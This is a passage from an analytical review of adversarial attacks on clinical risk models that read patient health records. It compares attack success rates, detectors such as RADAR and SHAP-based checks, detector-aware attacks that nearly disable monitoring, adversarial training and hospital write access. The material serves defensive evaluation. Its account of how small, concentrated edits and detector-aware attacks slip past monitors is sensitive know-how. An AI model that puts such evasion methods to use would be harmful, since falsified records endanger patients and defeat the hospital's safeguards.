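| Greedy search (FSGS) | No | 58,000 | 84% |
| FEAT-B | No | 7,108 | 94% |
| FEAT | Yes | 20 | 94% |

With gradients, the attack needed about 350 times fewer queries but was no more successful. This suggests that an attacker who can only query the model may do as much damage as one who has its parameters, if nobody limits the number of queries.

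The 94 percent isn't comparable with MedAttacker's 12 to 15 percent. Bao and colleagues describe no rule that substitutes must come from the same category, so their attacks could make much cruder edits. Their notation also leaves unclear whether one change means a single code at one visit or a whole visit. If it means a whole visit, six changes might rewrite six visits. The two percentages also have different denominators. Bao and colleagues' model correctly classified 93.2 percent of test patients, so an attack that flips only correct predictions couldn't reach 94 percent of the whole test set.

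They also found that the model depended heavily on very few inputs. Changing one feature moved its output by 0.24 on average, while changing most others moved it by less than 0.04. An attacker has little reason to spread changes widely against a model like that.

All of these attacks need a number from the model, either a probability or a predicted time. If a service returned only "high risk" or "low risk", they would have no score to improve, a limit Bao and colleagues acknowledge. Other attacks could still work with labels alone. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes one such attack, though on systems that question patients, not on models that read visit histories. The attackers used the labels to train a substitute model, and more than 84 percent of the inputs they built against the substitute also fooled the original.

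Newer clinical systems that use language models to search a patient's record and answer questions may be more fragile. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested such systems on MIMIC-IV with errors in the records, the values or the questions. Their average success rate fell from 62.2 percent on clean questions to 37.9 percent on noisy ones. The benchmark measures how the systems cope with noise, and an attacker who chose the most harmful errors could probably lower the rate further.

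## Detector trials: how many altered records are found, and at what cost

To judge a detector, a hospital needs to know what share of altered records it catches and what share of clean records it flags by mistake. The second figure matters because a detector that flagged every record would catch every attack but be useless. Few of the trials on health records report both figures clearly, and the trials' headline figures range from 53 to 100 percent.

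### RADAR: rebuilding the record

RADAR, the autoencoder-based detector that Wang and colleagues built for intensive-care grids, reads the 48 hours both forward and backward. An attention mechanism lets it refer back to particular hours while rebuilding the record, so it doesn't have to squeeze a long stay into one short summary. Three checks follow:

1. **Rebuilding error.** How far does the rebuilt record differ from the submitted one?
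2. **Shift in prediction.** How much does the target model's output change between the two versions?
3. **Uncertainty.** How undecided is the target model about the rebuilt version?

RADAR flags the record if any of these checks exceeds its threshold. The first two come from MagNet, a detector for images. The third was new and caught most of the altered records that RADAR found. It uses the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_i s_i \log s_i$, where $s_i$ is the probability of label $i$. With two labels, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model gives each a probability of one half.

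Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of death of 5 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.20. An attack raises the predicted risk to 55 percent. The autoencoder undoes part of the alteration, and the rebuilt record has a predicted risk of 40 percent. The entropy of that prediction is 0.67, close to the maximum, so RADAR flags the record even if the rebuilding error is normal.

The uncertainty check should work best when an attack barely crosses the cut-off, and less well when the attack leaves the model confident in the wrong label. It also can't distinguish an altered record from the unaltered record of a patient whose real risk is close to 50 percent.

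### More than 90 percent of which attacks?

Wang and colleagues report that RADAR filters out more than 90 percent of adversarial examples on MIMIC-III. The rate rose with the size of the perturbation, but they don't say which size the 90 percent refers to. They tested perturbation limits of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. These limits presumably apply to the total change, since the entries are scaled from 0 to 1 and none needs to change by more than 1. In this trial, the attack continued until it reached the limit, even if the label had already flipped.

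A real attacker would have little reason to keep altering a record after the prediction flips. When the researchers let the same attack stop at that point, its successful perturbations had an average total change of 0.79. Three of the five limits are larger than that, so part of the trial tested RADAR on alterations bigger than an attacker would typically need. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, also found that large perturbations were easier to detect than small ones.

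The attack here was the "enhanced" one, which adds a term meant to make altered records look realistic. Wang and colleagues compared it with the plain attack under a penalty on total change and under a penalty on the largest change. The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of altered records differs from that of clean ones.

| Attack | Total change | Largest change | Divergence from clean records |
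|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total change | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| The same, enhanced | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| Penalty on largest change | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| The same, enhanced | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

The extra term made the changes smaller in both cases, but it made the records more realistic only under the penalty on the largest change. Under the penalty on total change, the divergence went up. For changes of the same size, the enhanced attacks flipped more predictions than the plain ones, and RADAR caught fewer of them. Wang and colleagues show this in curves but don't state how much detection dropped.

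One of the two enhanced attacks spreads its changes more evenly by penalizing the largest one. It needed 51 percent more total change than the other attack, and its largest change was only 8 percent smaller. Its divergence was also 9 percent lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the more even spread. They don't say which of the two attacks RADAR detected more often, though that comparison would matter most here.

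### How many clean records does RADAR flag?

The tables in the RADAR paper describe the target model and the sizes of the attacks but do not report false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has to be inferred from the thresholds. In describing the method, Wang and colleagues suggest letting 95 percent of clean records pass each check. In the experiments, they mention only a threshold that 95 percent of clean records pass.

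If the 95 percent applies to all three checks together, RADAR flags 5 percent of clean records. If it applies to each check separately, RADAR flags 5 percent if the three checks always flag the same clean records, about 14 percent if the checks are independent, and 15 percent if no two checks ever flag the same one.

These false alarms would still give a hospital a decent hint that a prediction is unreliable. When RADAR flags a record, Wang and colleagues reverse the model's prediction, which they can do because there are only two labels. On a clean record, this corrects a wrong prediction but makes a correct one wrong. Accuracy on clean records didn't fall, and sometimes rose, so the model must have misclassified at least half of the flagged clean records, compared with 11 percent of clean records overall.

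Automatically reversing the prediction is a bad idea outside an experiment, because an attacker could then change a prediction just by making a record look suspicious enough to set off the alarm. Reversal also makes the reported accuracy on attacked records higher than a hospital should expect. With RADAR switched on, the model was more accurate on attacked records than on clean ones, because nearly every attacked record had a wrong predicted label to reverse.

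### Looking for odd explanations

Watson and Al Moubayed's detector examines the reasons for a prediction instead of the record itself. It uses SHAP values, which divide the prediction among the input features. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others.

The invented patient's October visit includes codes for shortness of breath and hypertension. With her other codes unchanged, her predicted risk of heart failure is 0.03 with neither code, 0.11 with hypertension alone, 0.31 with shortness of breath alone, and 0.62 with both. Adding shortness of breath raises the risk by 0.28 if hypertension is absent and by 0.51 if it is present, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.40. The value for hypertension, calculated the same way, is 0.20. Apart from rounding, the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.03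 to 0.62. With hundreds of codes there are far too many combinations to try, so Watson and Al Moubayed use an approximation based on gradients.

This way of detecting attacks comes from research on images. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a neural network on SHAP values from the inner layers of an image classifier. Watson and Al Moubayed applied the idea to health records altered by LAVA and to chest X-rays altered by two standard image attacks. One version of their detector is a small network trained on the SHAP values of both clean and altered records. Two others are autoencoders that learn to rebuild the SHAP values of clean records and flag any record whose values they rebuild badly. They compared these detectors with an older method, kernel density, which checks whether a record falls in a sparsely populated region of the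 target model's last hidden layer.

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, attack seen in training | X-rays, other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both kinds | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Autoencoder | 65% | 53% | 79% | 77–79% |
| Variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83–84% | 66–72% |

(The figures are accuracies, the share of all records, clean and altered, that the detector labels correctly.)

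How impressive these results are depends on the share of altered records in the test, which Watson and Al Moubayed don't state. If the test included every record in both its original and altered forms, guessing would score 50 percent. If it included every original but only the altered records whose label LAVA had flipped, most records would be clean, and answering "unaltered" every time would score about 72 percent on MIMIC-III and 78 percent on Henan-Renmin.

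The low scores make an equal mix of clean and altered records more likely. The autoencoder versions end with a classifier trained to separate the two by their rebuilding error. If 78 percent of its training examples had been clean, it could have scored 78 percent by labeling every record clean, so a score of 53 percent would be hard to explain. That score is easier to explain with an equal mix, where guessing would get about 50 percent.

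The network trained on both kinds of record scored 77 and 81 percent, but these results need a separate baseline. Its "altered" class seems to include clean records that the target model had misclassified, so always guessing the larger class would score around 60 percent. Both results are still clearly better than that.

But the network may recognize only LAVA. On X-rays, it was almost perfect against the attack it had trained on and roughly at chance against the other one. Nobody ran the equivalent test on health records. The main argument for the autoencoders is that they still worked against a new X-ray attack. On health records, though, they did no better than kernel density on MIMIC-III and considerably worse on Henan-Renmin. They also aren't trained only on clean data, because their final classifier needs examples of altered records.

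Watson and Al Moubayed think LAVA is hard to detect because choosing edits by saliency disturbs the SHAP values less than the image attacks do. Although LAVA edits the most influential entries, it probably causes less disturbance because it makes only a few changes, whereas an image attack may change every pixel. The rest of LAVA's explanation stays nearly intact.

The autoencoder versions also made a disproportionate share of their mistakes on X-rays of sick patients. Of the images they misjudged, 40 percent showed the heart condition that the model was predicting, compared with 29 percent of the dataset. If the same happened with health records, sick patients would get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

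### A correct prediction with a false explanation

Razmi and colleagues studied an attack that changes the explanation for a prediction without changing the predicted label. It searches for small changes that make RETAIN's table of contributions resemble another patient's. A doctor might then see a correct warning that a patient is likely to die, attributed to potassium when the prediction was actually based on falling blood pressure.

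RADAR caught 100 percent of conventional adversarial examples against RETAIN, but a much smaller share of those from an attack that doesn't need to change the model's prediction. This is most likely because two of RADAR's three checks examine the model's predictions, including the uncertainty check, which contributed most to detection in the original trial. If the prediction barely changes, there can be little for either check to detect.

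The first version of the attack left some records with the right label but unusual confidence, because changing the explanation tended to move the prediction toward the cut-off and the attack then had to push it back. A second version kept the model confident in its original label and passed the prediction checks more often. Smaller perturbations were also harder for RADAR to catch, but they changed the explanation less.

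The changes that got past RADAR were few and fairly large, mostly in the last hours of the stay. Razmi and colleagues attribute the poor detection to their small number. This is evidence that an attacker does not have to spread changes thinly to avoid a detector, although the comparison is imperfect because the conventional attack and the interpretation attack differ in their aims as well as in where they make changes.

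Nobody has tried Watson and Al Moubayed's detector, which looks for unusual explanations, on an attack that targets explanations. The attack copies the explanation of a real patient or the average explanation of a real group, so the detector may well accept it.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

None of these figures comes from an attacker who had access to the detector and optimized against it. Razmi and colleagues came closest, since they knew what kinds of checks RADAR makes, but their attack didn't use RADAR itself. The precedent from images is discouraging. A paper by Carlini and Wagner, listed in the survey *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), is subtitled "Bypassing ten detection methods".

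In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on ordinary attacks against time-series models, then built an attack designed to fool both the target model and the detector. They tested it with four kinds of neural network on six public datasets, including household power use and hand movements. Both columns show average F1 scores, which combine recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1.

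| Attack | Target model's F1 | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Aware of the detector | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The attack became slightly less effective against the target model but nearly disabled the detector. This is close to a worst case, because the attacker had full access to the same detector used in the evaluation, and Sokerin and colleagues picked the most favorable settings for each attack. The approach worked poorly with an attack that could only query the models. A hospital that keeps its detector private would probably detect more attacks than the table suggests, at least for a while.

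Attackers may also find health records harder to adapt to than these series. Each of the six datasets contains a single measurement over time, so the attacker doesn't have to keep a dozen linked laboratory values consistent. But real blood pressure series are noisier than a recording of a hand movement, which makes small alterations easier to hide.

In radiology, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is much more optimistic. It presents a detector that changes an image slightly and measures how far the prediction moves, and it reports unusually high detection even when the attacker has full access to the target model. It also lists as a strength that no adaptive attack can be built against the method. These claims deserve suspicion until other groups have tried hard to break the detector. The method also doesn't carry over easily to medical codes,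 because a diagnosis code can't be changed slightly the way an image can.

### Newer detectors for patient data

The most recent trial on clinical time series is *ROAST*, which trains detectors only on the patients whose data is hardest to attack. Training on patients with erratic readings can lead a detector to accept almost any reading as normal. On the MIMIC data, ROAST kept 889 of 13,000 patients. It then added altered readings from some of those 889 to the training data, so that the detector wouldn't flag too many normal readings from the other patients.

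Averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five detectors, recall on the patients who are easiest to attack rose from 0.65 to 0.71. This modest gain still leaves more than a quarter of the altered readings undetected. Against PGD, one of the four attacks, recall was 0.62, lower than the 0.65 achieved by training on all patients plus altered readings.

The thresholds behind these figures would be unusable in a hospital. Most of the detectors were set up for training data in which half the records are altered. When trained on clean records alone with the same setting, such a detector puts its threshold around the middle of the clean scores, so it flags roughly half of all clean records. The precision figures under one white-box attack reflect this:

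| Detector | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, ROAST |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| One-class SVM | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |

If half the test records were altered as well, flagging records at random would give a precision of 0.50. MAD-GAN, which learns how several measurements move together over short windows, is the exception. But some of the alterations were easy to detect. For the MIMIC data, the altered pacemaker rates had to lie between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest rate in the real data was 130, so a simple limit at 130 would have caught them all.

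The attacks also altered only one vital sign per dataset and were designed without regard to the detector. The ROAST paper notes both limits and predicts that an attacker who knew about the detector could lower its recall.

Another approach compares parts of the record that an attacker would have to alter separately. Wang's (2022) dissertation, *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, which also covers RADAR, proposes MATCH, a detector that checks whether different types of data about the same patient agree. For example, if someone lowered a patient's creatinine at six visits, the doctor's notes might still discuss failing kidneys. This check is appealing against spread-out changes because more altered visits mean more notes that could contradict them.

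### Why the results are so far apart

On the same scale, RADAR looks much better than the SHAP detector. Catching 90 percent of altered records while flagging 5 to 14 percent of clean ones amounts to an accuracy of 88 to 93 percent on an equal mix, compared with 77 percent. But the two never faced the same attack:

| Trial | Data | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Hourly values | Their own, on an LSTM | Over 90% caught |
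| Razmi and colleagues | Hourly values | Conventional, on RETAIN | 100% caught |
| Razmi and colleagues | Hourly values | On the explanation | Far fewer caught |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Coded or binned features | LAVA, on RETAIN | 77% and 81% accuracy |
| ROAST | One vital sign | Four standard attacks | About 71% caught |

Wang and colleagues left out LAVA because it works only on binary codes. Watson and Al Moubayed compared their detector with kernel density, not with RADAR. Each pair of detector and attack was therefore tested in a separate experiment, and the results don't show which detector is better. The two RADAR results aren't fully independent, because Li Xiong of Emory University co-wrote both papers.

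LAVA's changes are probably harder for any detector to find than changes to the hourly grid. LAVA flips only a few codes, and codes are often missing from unaltered records too. A sudden jump in an hourly reading is easier to notice because there are readings from an hour earlier and an hour later to compare it with.

### Nobody has tested changes deliberately spread over visits

None of these trials used an attack designed to spread changes across separate visits. RADAR's trial included a penalty that encourages spreading changes across the hours of a single stay, but most of the perturbation still fell in the latest hours. Watson and Al Moubayed used real LAVA edits, but most MIMIC-III patients have only one admission. The other trials used sensor readings or general time series.

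None of them used a cumulative test such as CUSUM either. One version of RADAR's reconstruction error comes close, because it adds up the errors over the whole grid, but it adds their sizes and ignores their direction. This loses most of the benefit of summing. In the toy model with six visits, equal changes at all six visits moved the plain sum of deviations by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for the single change. If the detector ignores the direction of each deviation, the expected total rises by only 0.84 for the equal changes and 0.76 for the single one, because a small shift in one direction makes some deviations larger and others smaller, and these effects largely cancel.

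In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) take the distinction between local and spread-out changes more seriously than the other designers. Their detector for general time series runs two tests and uses the higher score. One test uses wavelets, which pick up brief local disturbances. The other uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into regular cycles and picks up disturbances that run through all of it. They accept extra false alarms because they consider a missed attack worse.

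Outpatient histories would be difficult for the second test. A standard Fourier transform assumes evenly spaced measurements, and clinic visits come at irregular intervals. In addition, an equal change at every visit shifts the patient's average without adding a cycle, and an average slightly lower than expected is not unusual.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers can do well by concentrating their changes. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attack on forecasting models that acts only when the model's confidence is high and targets the time steps with the most impact. This attack was harder to detect than the one it was compared with. The experiments didn't involve patients, but together with the results on explanations they suggest that an attacker gains more against current detectors from a few changes than from many tiny ones.

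### Nine true alarms among thousands

Most trials test a detector on a set in which a large share of the records are altered. In a real hospital the share would presumably be tiny, so a much larger proportion of the alarms would be false.

Suppose a hospital runs RADAR on 100,000 records, 10 of which are altered. With a detection rate of 90 percent, RADAR catches 9 of them. If its three checks each pass 95 percent of clean records, it also flags between 5,000 and 15,000 clean records, depending on how often the checks flag the same records. At best, one alarm in about 560 is real, and at worst one in about 1,670. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would work for 420 to 1,250 hours to find the nine altered records.

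The same detector looks excellent when altered records are common:

| Altered records out of 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5,000–15,000 | 0.06–0.2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950–14,850 | 6–15% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500–7,500 | 86–95% |

The SHAP detector would do worse. If its 77 percent accuracy holds equally for clean and altered records, it would find about 8 of the 10 and raise 23,000 false alarms.

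Checking records again after every visit produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per check, a patient with ten visits would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual patients. *ROAST* cites hospital research that links false alarms to slower responses to later, genuine ones, so a detector that often raises false alarms could do harm even without an attack.

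If 10 in 100,000 records are altered, half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than 9 clean records. It would have to pass 99.99 percent of clean records instead of 95 percent. RADAR would catch fewer altered records at that setting, because its detection rate falls as more clean records pass.

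## How the choice and training of the model change the result

A hospital that can't handle thousands of false alarms could instead look for a prediction model that is hard to fool. Ye and colleagues made the most direct comparison of models by running MedAttacker against three of them, with up to five substitutions per patient. RETAIN (2016) is a recurrent network. SAnD (2018) is a Transformer, which reads all visits at once and uses attention to relate each visit to the others. HiTANet (2020) also accounts for the time between visits. All three models are now old, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer ones.

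| Target model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from Transformers because the attack flipped fewer than 5 percent of SAnD's predictions for heart failure and dementia. They don't mention kidney disease when making this recommendation, although SAnD was easier to attack than RETAIN on that condition.

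HiTANet is a bigger problem for this advice because it also appears to contain a Transformer, which adds timing information to each visit. (Razmi and colleagues list it among recurrent networks, apparently by mistake.) If it does contain one, both the hardest and the easiest model to attack for heart failure and dementia were Transformers, so the design alone can't explain the difference. HiTANet was vulnerable to PWWS, the adapted text attack, as well as to MedAttacker. PWWS flipped between 20 and 25 percent of its predictions.

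Ye and colleagues' explanation is also weak. They argue that errors accumulate as a recurrent network moves from step to step, and cite a paper on animating characters. Errors do build up when a network generates a sequence by using each output as the next input. But RETAIN reads visits that a clinic has already recorded, and makes one prediction at the end.

### Robust, or just unresponsive?

As a check on the kidney result, random substitutions flipped 1.90 percent of SAnD's predictions for kidney disease but only 0.38 percent for heart failure. Random changes should mostly flip predictions for patients who are already close to the cut-off, so the kidney version of SAnD probably had more of these patients. Apparently, training the same design twice can produce models that differ as much as models of two different designs.

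Ye and colleagues don't report how accurate the three models were before the attack, which makes low attack success rates hard to interpret. Three quarters of the patients in their data didn't have the disease, so a model that always predicted no disease would be right 75 percent of the time, and no edit to a record could change its prediction. There is no evidence that SAnD was this bad, but a model that responds weakly to a patient's codes will look robust in this test whether or not it predicts the disease accurately.

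A low success rate can also mean that the attack was poorly suited to the model. TextBugger, another adapted text attack, flipped four of SAnD's heart failure predictions, while random changes flipped seven. Both counts are very small, but an attack that does no better than random changes is little guide to how many predictions a better one could flip. Nobody ran an attack with access to gradients, such as LAVA, on SAnD.

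Transformers have resisted attacks much better on medical images. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports that they matched convolutional networks, an older design for images, on unaltered tissue slides and were "orders of magnitude more robust" to attacks. This result may not apply to health records, because the study didn't compare transformers with recurrent networks and its slides aren't sequences of visits.

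### What makes a coded record attackable

Wang, Han and colleagues use theory to work out when greedy search, which adds the most helpful change at each step, comes close to the best possible attack.

Let $g(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach using any of the changes in a set $S$. The submodularity ratio compares what several further changes achieve one by one with what they achieve together:

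$$\gamma = \min_{S,A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \left[ g(S \cup \{a\}) - g(S) \right]}{g(S \cup A) - g(S)}$$

Here $A$ is a group of changes not yet in $S$. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible result, which is 63 percent if $\gamma$ is 1 and 39 percent if $\gamma$ is 0.5.

For the invented patient with heart failure codes, deleting hypertension from March lowers the predicted risk by 0.087, and deleting cholesterol from October lowers it by 0.071. Deleting both lowers it by 0.161, slightly more than the 0.158 sum of the separate reductions. The ratio of that sum to the combined reduction is just below 1, so an attacker who tests codes one at a time would find this pair easily.

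The guarantee for greedy search can be much weaker when a history repeats the same diagnosis at many visits. Suppose a model needs to see diabetes only once, and the code appears at two visits. Deleting either code lowers the risk by 0.01, but deleting both lowers it by 0.30. The ratio of the separate effects to the joint effect is then 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07, and greedy search is guaranteed only 6 percent of the best possible reduction. It may miss the pair because neither deletion does much on its own. Attacks that depend on changes at several visits can therefore be the hardest for greedy search to find, even when they would work.

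Wang, Han and colleagues prove that the ratio has a higher lower bound when the model's output is smoother, meaning that its slope doesn't change abruptly as codes change. "Attackability" in their sense describes how reliably a simple search finds good attacks, so an erratic model isn't necessarily safer for a hospital. It may have just as many weaknesses that are harder to find, and better search methods can still find them. Bao and colleagues' search, for example, needed fewer changes than earlier attacks on categorical data and between a tenth and a third of the computing effort.

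Wang, Han and colleagues used the theory to develop a faster attack, which uses gradients to shortlist the changes worth testing, but not a way to train safer models. An overlapping group, Zhou, Han and colleagues, later introduced a training method in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (2024). They trace the risk to how sensitive the prediction is to each feature and where the model draws the boundary between labels. They measure both from gradients and use the measure in training, without generating any attacks.

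Reducing the model's dependence on a few features would probably change where an attacker alters the record. In the six-visit toy model, deleting a code of weight 2 from the two visits with the most attention flipped the prediction. If attention were equal at every visit, the attacker would have to delete the code from four. At the rate of accidental omissions assumed there, 58 percent of unaltered histories lack the code in at least two visits, but only 7 percent lack it in at least four, so the altered record would look less ordinary.

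### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is a more direct approach. At each step of training, the developer searches for a small alteration that makes the current model do badly, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of altered records within the budget, $y$ is the true label and $L$ measures the error.

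The inner search is difficult for coded records because a developer can't check every combination of edits for every patient in every round. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, search over the probability of each edit instead. For example, the search might start with a 30 percent chance of deleting a hypertension code and follow the gradient to raise or lower that chance. It can then draw altered records from the final probabilities.

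There seems to be no published figure for how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered visit histories. Some loss is likely if the model is trained to withstand many changes to a record. A visit in Ye and colleagues' data has only four or five codes, so a model trained to withstand any five deletions must give the same answer with or without the patient's latest visit, even when that visit should change the answer. Training only against plausible substitutions would make this requirement more reasonable, but it would prepare the model only for attackers who follow the same rules about what is plausible.

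The closest figures come from biomedical text, and they are inconsistent. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi, 2021) reports that altering characters lowered performance by 21 percentage points on average, and altering words lowered it by 18.9. Training on a mixture of clean and altered text improved robustness by 11.3 points, a little over half of the loss. It also raised performance on clean text by 2.4 points, perhaps because the altered examples served as extra training data.

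By contrast, adversarial training made almost no difference to a model that sorts research papers by type. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 25.41 percent before the training and 25.31 percent after. Combining adversarial training with masking, which hides parts of the text during training, lowered the rate to 19.94 percent. Adding masking does not seem to have reduced performance on clean text, since the published scores imply an F1 of 0.671 with or without it.

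The model may also learn to resist only the attack it trained on. Wang and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for building a detector, RADAR, instead. The pathology study likewise found that robust training required precise knowledge of the attack. A model trained against edits to the latest visit might still be vulnerable to edits scattered over earlier ones.

### Rebuilding the record first

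A hospital can also clean the model's input instead of changing the model. RADAR's autoencoder can be used both to detect attacks and to clean records. It rebuilds the submitted record, and the hospital gives the model the rebuilt version in the hope that the perturbation is gone.

In the RADAR trial, rebuilding alone improved the model's accuracy and F1 score on altered records by more than 10 percent. The detector, combined with the rule that reversed the prediction whenever a record was flagged, added more than 60 percent to accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when the model reads rebuilt versions of clean records. A hospital that used rebuilding as its only defense would have to rebuild every patient's records, and smoothing away a real jump in creatinine could hide kidney failure.

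Razmi and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder to protect RETAIN's explanations. They compared it with SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations from many copies of a record, here 50, each with random noise added. On 100 altered records, rebuilding the records with the autoencoder did better on all three measures. Two of these compare the most influential entries before and after the attack, one overall and one hour by hour. The third measures how far each explanation has shifted over time.

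They give two reasons for this result, and both depend on the attack making a few large changes. The autoencoder can shrink a sudden jump, and it can recover the original explanation from the hours around the jump. If an attacker raises one heart rate from 88 to 100 while the readings before and after it stay near 88, the autoencoder can use those readings to estimate the correct value. If the attacker raises every reading by two beats per minute, the surrounding readings are wrong too, and the rebuilt series will probably stay two beats too high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rebuilding works against changes spread evenly over a stay. The search for the attack also left out the autoencoder, which an adaptive attacker could include.

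With medical codes, rebuilding might restore a chronic diagnosis that is missing from two of six visits. It would be much less likely to do so if the attacker had removed the diagnosis from five.

### The models that hospitals are moving to

No published study seems to have tested changes spread across visits on Transformers pretrained on health records or on large language models that process patient histories. *SurvAttack*, from December 2024, appears to be the newest attack on coded visit histories, and it targeted survival models. Limited access to pretrained models may be part of the reason. Razmi and colleagues note that pretrained models for medical codes are often not public because they were trained on sensitive patient data, and they chose RETAIN for their attack.

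When developers of these models report on "robustness", they often mean something other than resistance to adversarial changes. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a Transformer pretrained on long sequences of medical codes. Its robustness results concern moving the model between health systems that record care differently. A model can perform well at a hospital in another country and still change its prediction when someone edits five carefully chosen codes. The paper also suggests that the choice of architecture matters less than it once did, at least for accuracy, because different architectures made only mild differences while pretraining helped a lot.

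Researchers have mostly measured how harmless variation affects language models. The test closest to a patient history is *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), in which five models made a diagnosis from a sequence of evidence. Inserting a repeated finding, a paraphrase of an existing one or irrelevant text should not affect the diagnosis, but it changed between 8.3 and 31.7 percent of final diagnoses. Software that manages how the model uses evidence reduced this to between 1.1 and 3.8 percent.

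Repeated findings would be especially awkward for a detector. Each one is true, it agrees with the rest of the record, and real records are full of repetition. A check for implausible or contradictory entries would have nothing to flag. (A changed diagnosis in this test isn't necessarily a wrong one, since some of the original answers may have been mistaken.)

A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still be sensitive to wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested how well language models decide what care a patient needs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was slightly more accurate than physicians on the original descriptions, at 91.7 percent against 90.5 percent. Rewriting the descriptions in a more colorful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and lowered that of Qwen2.5-32B, another older model, by 15.9 points.

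*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina and Hao, 2025) compared four language models with human experts on 800 clinical descriptions. The models were more sensitive to changes in the patient's gender and the writing style, while the experts were more sensitive to changes in format, such as a summary written by a language model. A doctor who checks a model's advice against an AI summary may therefore be a less independent safeguard than one who checks it against the record.

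An attacker may need to add only a few details to affect a language model. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), models estimated patients' risk of hospitalization in 44,000 simulations. Adding clinically irrelevant details shifted their estimates in nearly all settings, but the instability leveled off after a few. Prompts in a clinical style reduced the instability somewhat, while prompts that asked for logical reasoning increased it.

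None of these tests searched for the most damaging change, so their figures probably understate the damage an attacker could do. MedAttacker's chosen substitutions did far more damage than random ones on the older models, but the gap could be quite different for language models.

Attacks on medical language models have so far mostly targeted other weaknesses. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods for Adversarial Robust Large Language Model Intelligent Agents for Medical Decision-Making Tasks* (2026) simulated four kinds of attack, including confusing drug names and false evidence. These attacks succeeded against a defended system between 6.2 and 11.3 percent of the time. The defended system worked best when altered examples made up 30 percent of its training data, and did worse with more or fewer. A rival system that relied on adversarial training performed poorly on inputs with misleading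 hints inserted.

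## Evidence from working health systems: access, motive and safeguards

The experiments described so far assumed the attacker could change the record. In a working hospital, the attacker must have permission to change it or take over the login of someone who has that permission, and most changes leave a trace.

### Who can write to a record

Many people can add to a patient's record, but few can change what is already there without leaving the old version behind. Arrangements differ between hospitals, but a typical one looks like this:

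| Who | Can add | Can change a past visit? | Where the original survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or nurse | Notes, diagnoses, vital signs | Yes, as a dated addendum or correction | Earlier version in the record |
| Coder or biller | Billing codes | Yes, with a corrected claim | Insurer's copy of the first claim |
| Patient | Questionnaires, home readings | Only by requesting a correction | The record itself |
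| Outside laboratory | Test results | Yes, with a corrected result | Laboratory's own system |
| Intruder with a stolen login | Whatever the login's owner can | Whatever the login's owner can | Same places as for the owner |
| Database engineer | Almost anything | Yes, perhaps with no addendum | Backups, insurers, laboratories |

The engineer is a special case because prediction models often run on a copy of the record that doctors see, and software has filled the gaps and rescaled the values in that copy. Someone who alters the copy can change the prediction while the doctors' version stays correct. The copy is also the only place where an attacker could make the sparse changes that Sun and colleagues' attack requires, because the filled-in hours are separate entries there.

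*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) proposes a safeguard that would detect changes made to data after it is recorded. When a device or clinician first captures the data, the hospital computes and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. Before the model runs, the hospital computes the hash again and compares the two. The check would expose an altered copy, but it would miss a false diagnosis that a doctor typed in at the visit. Honest corrections also change the hash, so the hospital would need a new one for every approved version.

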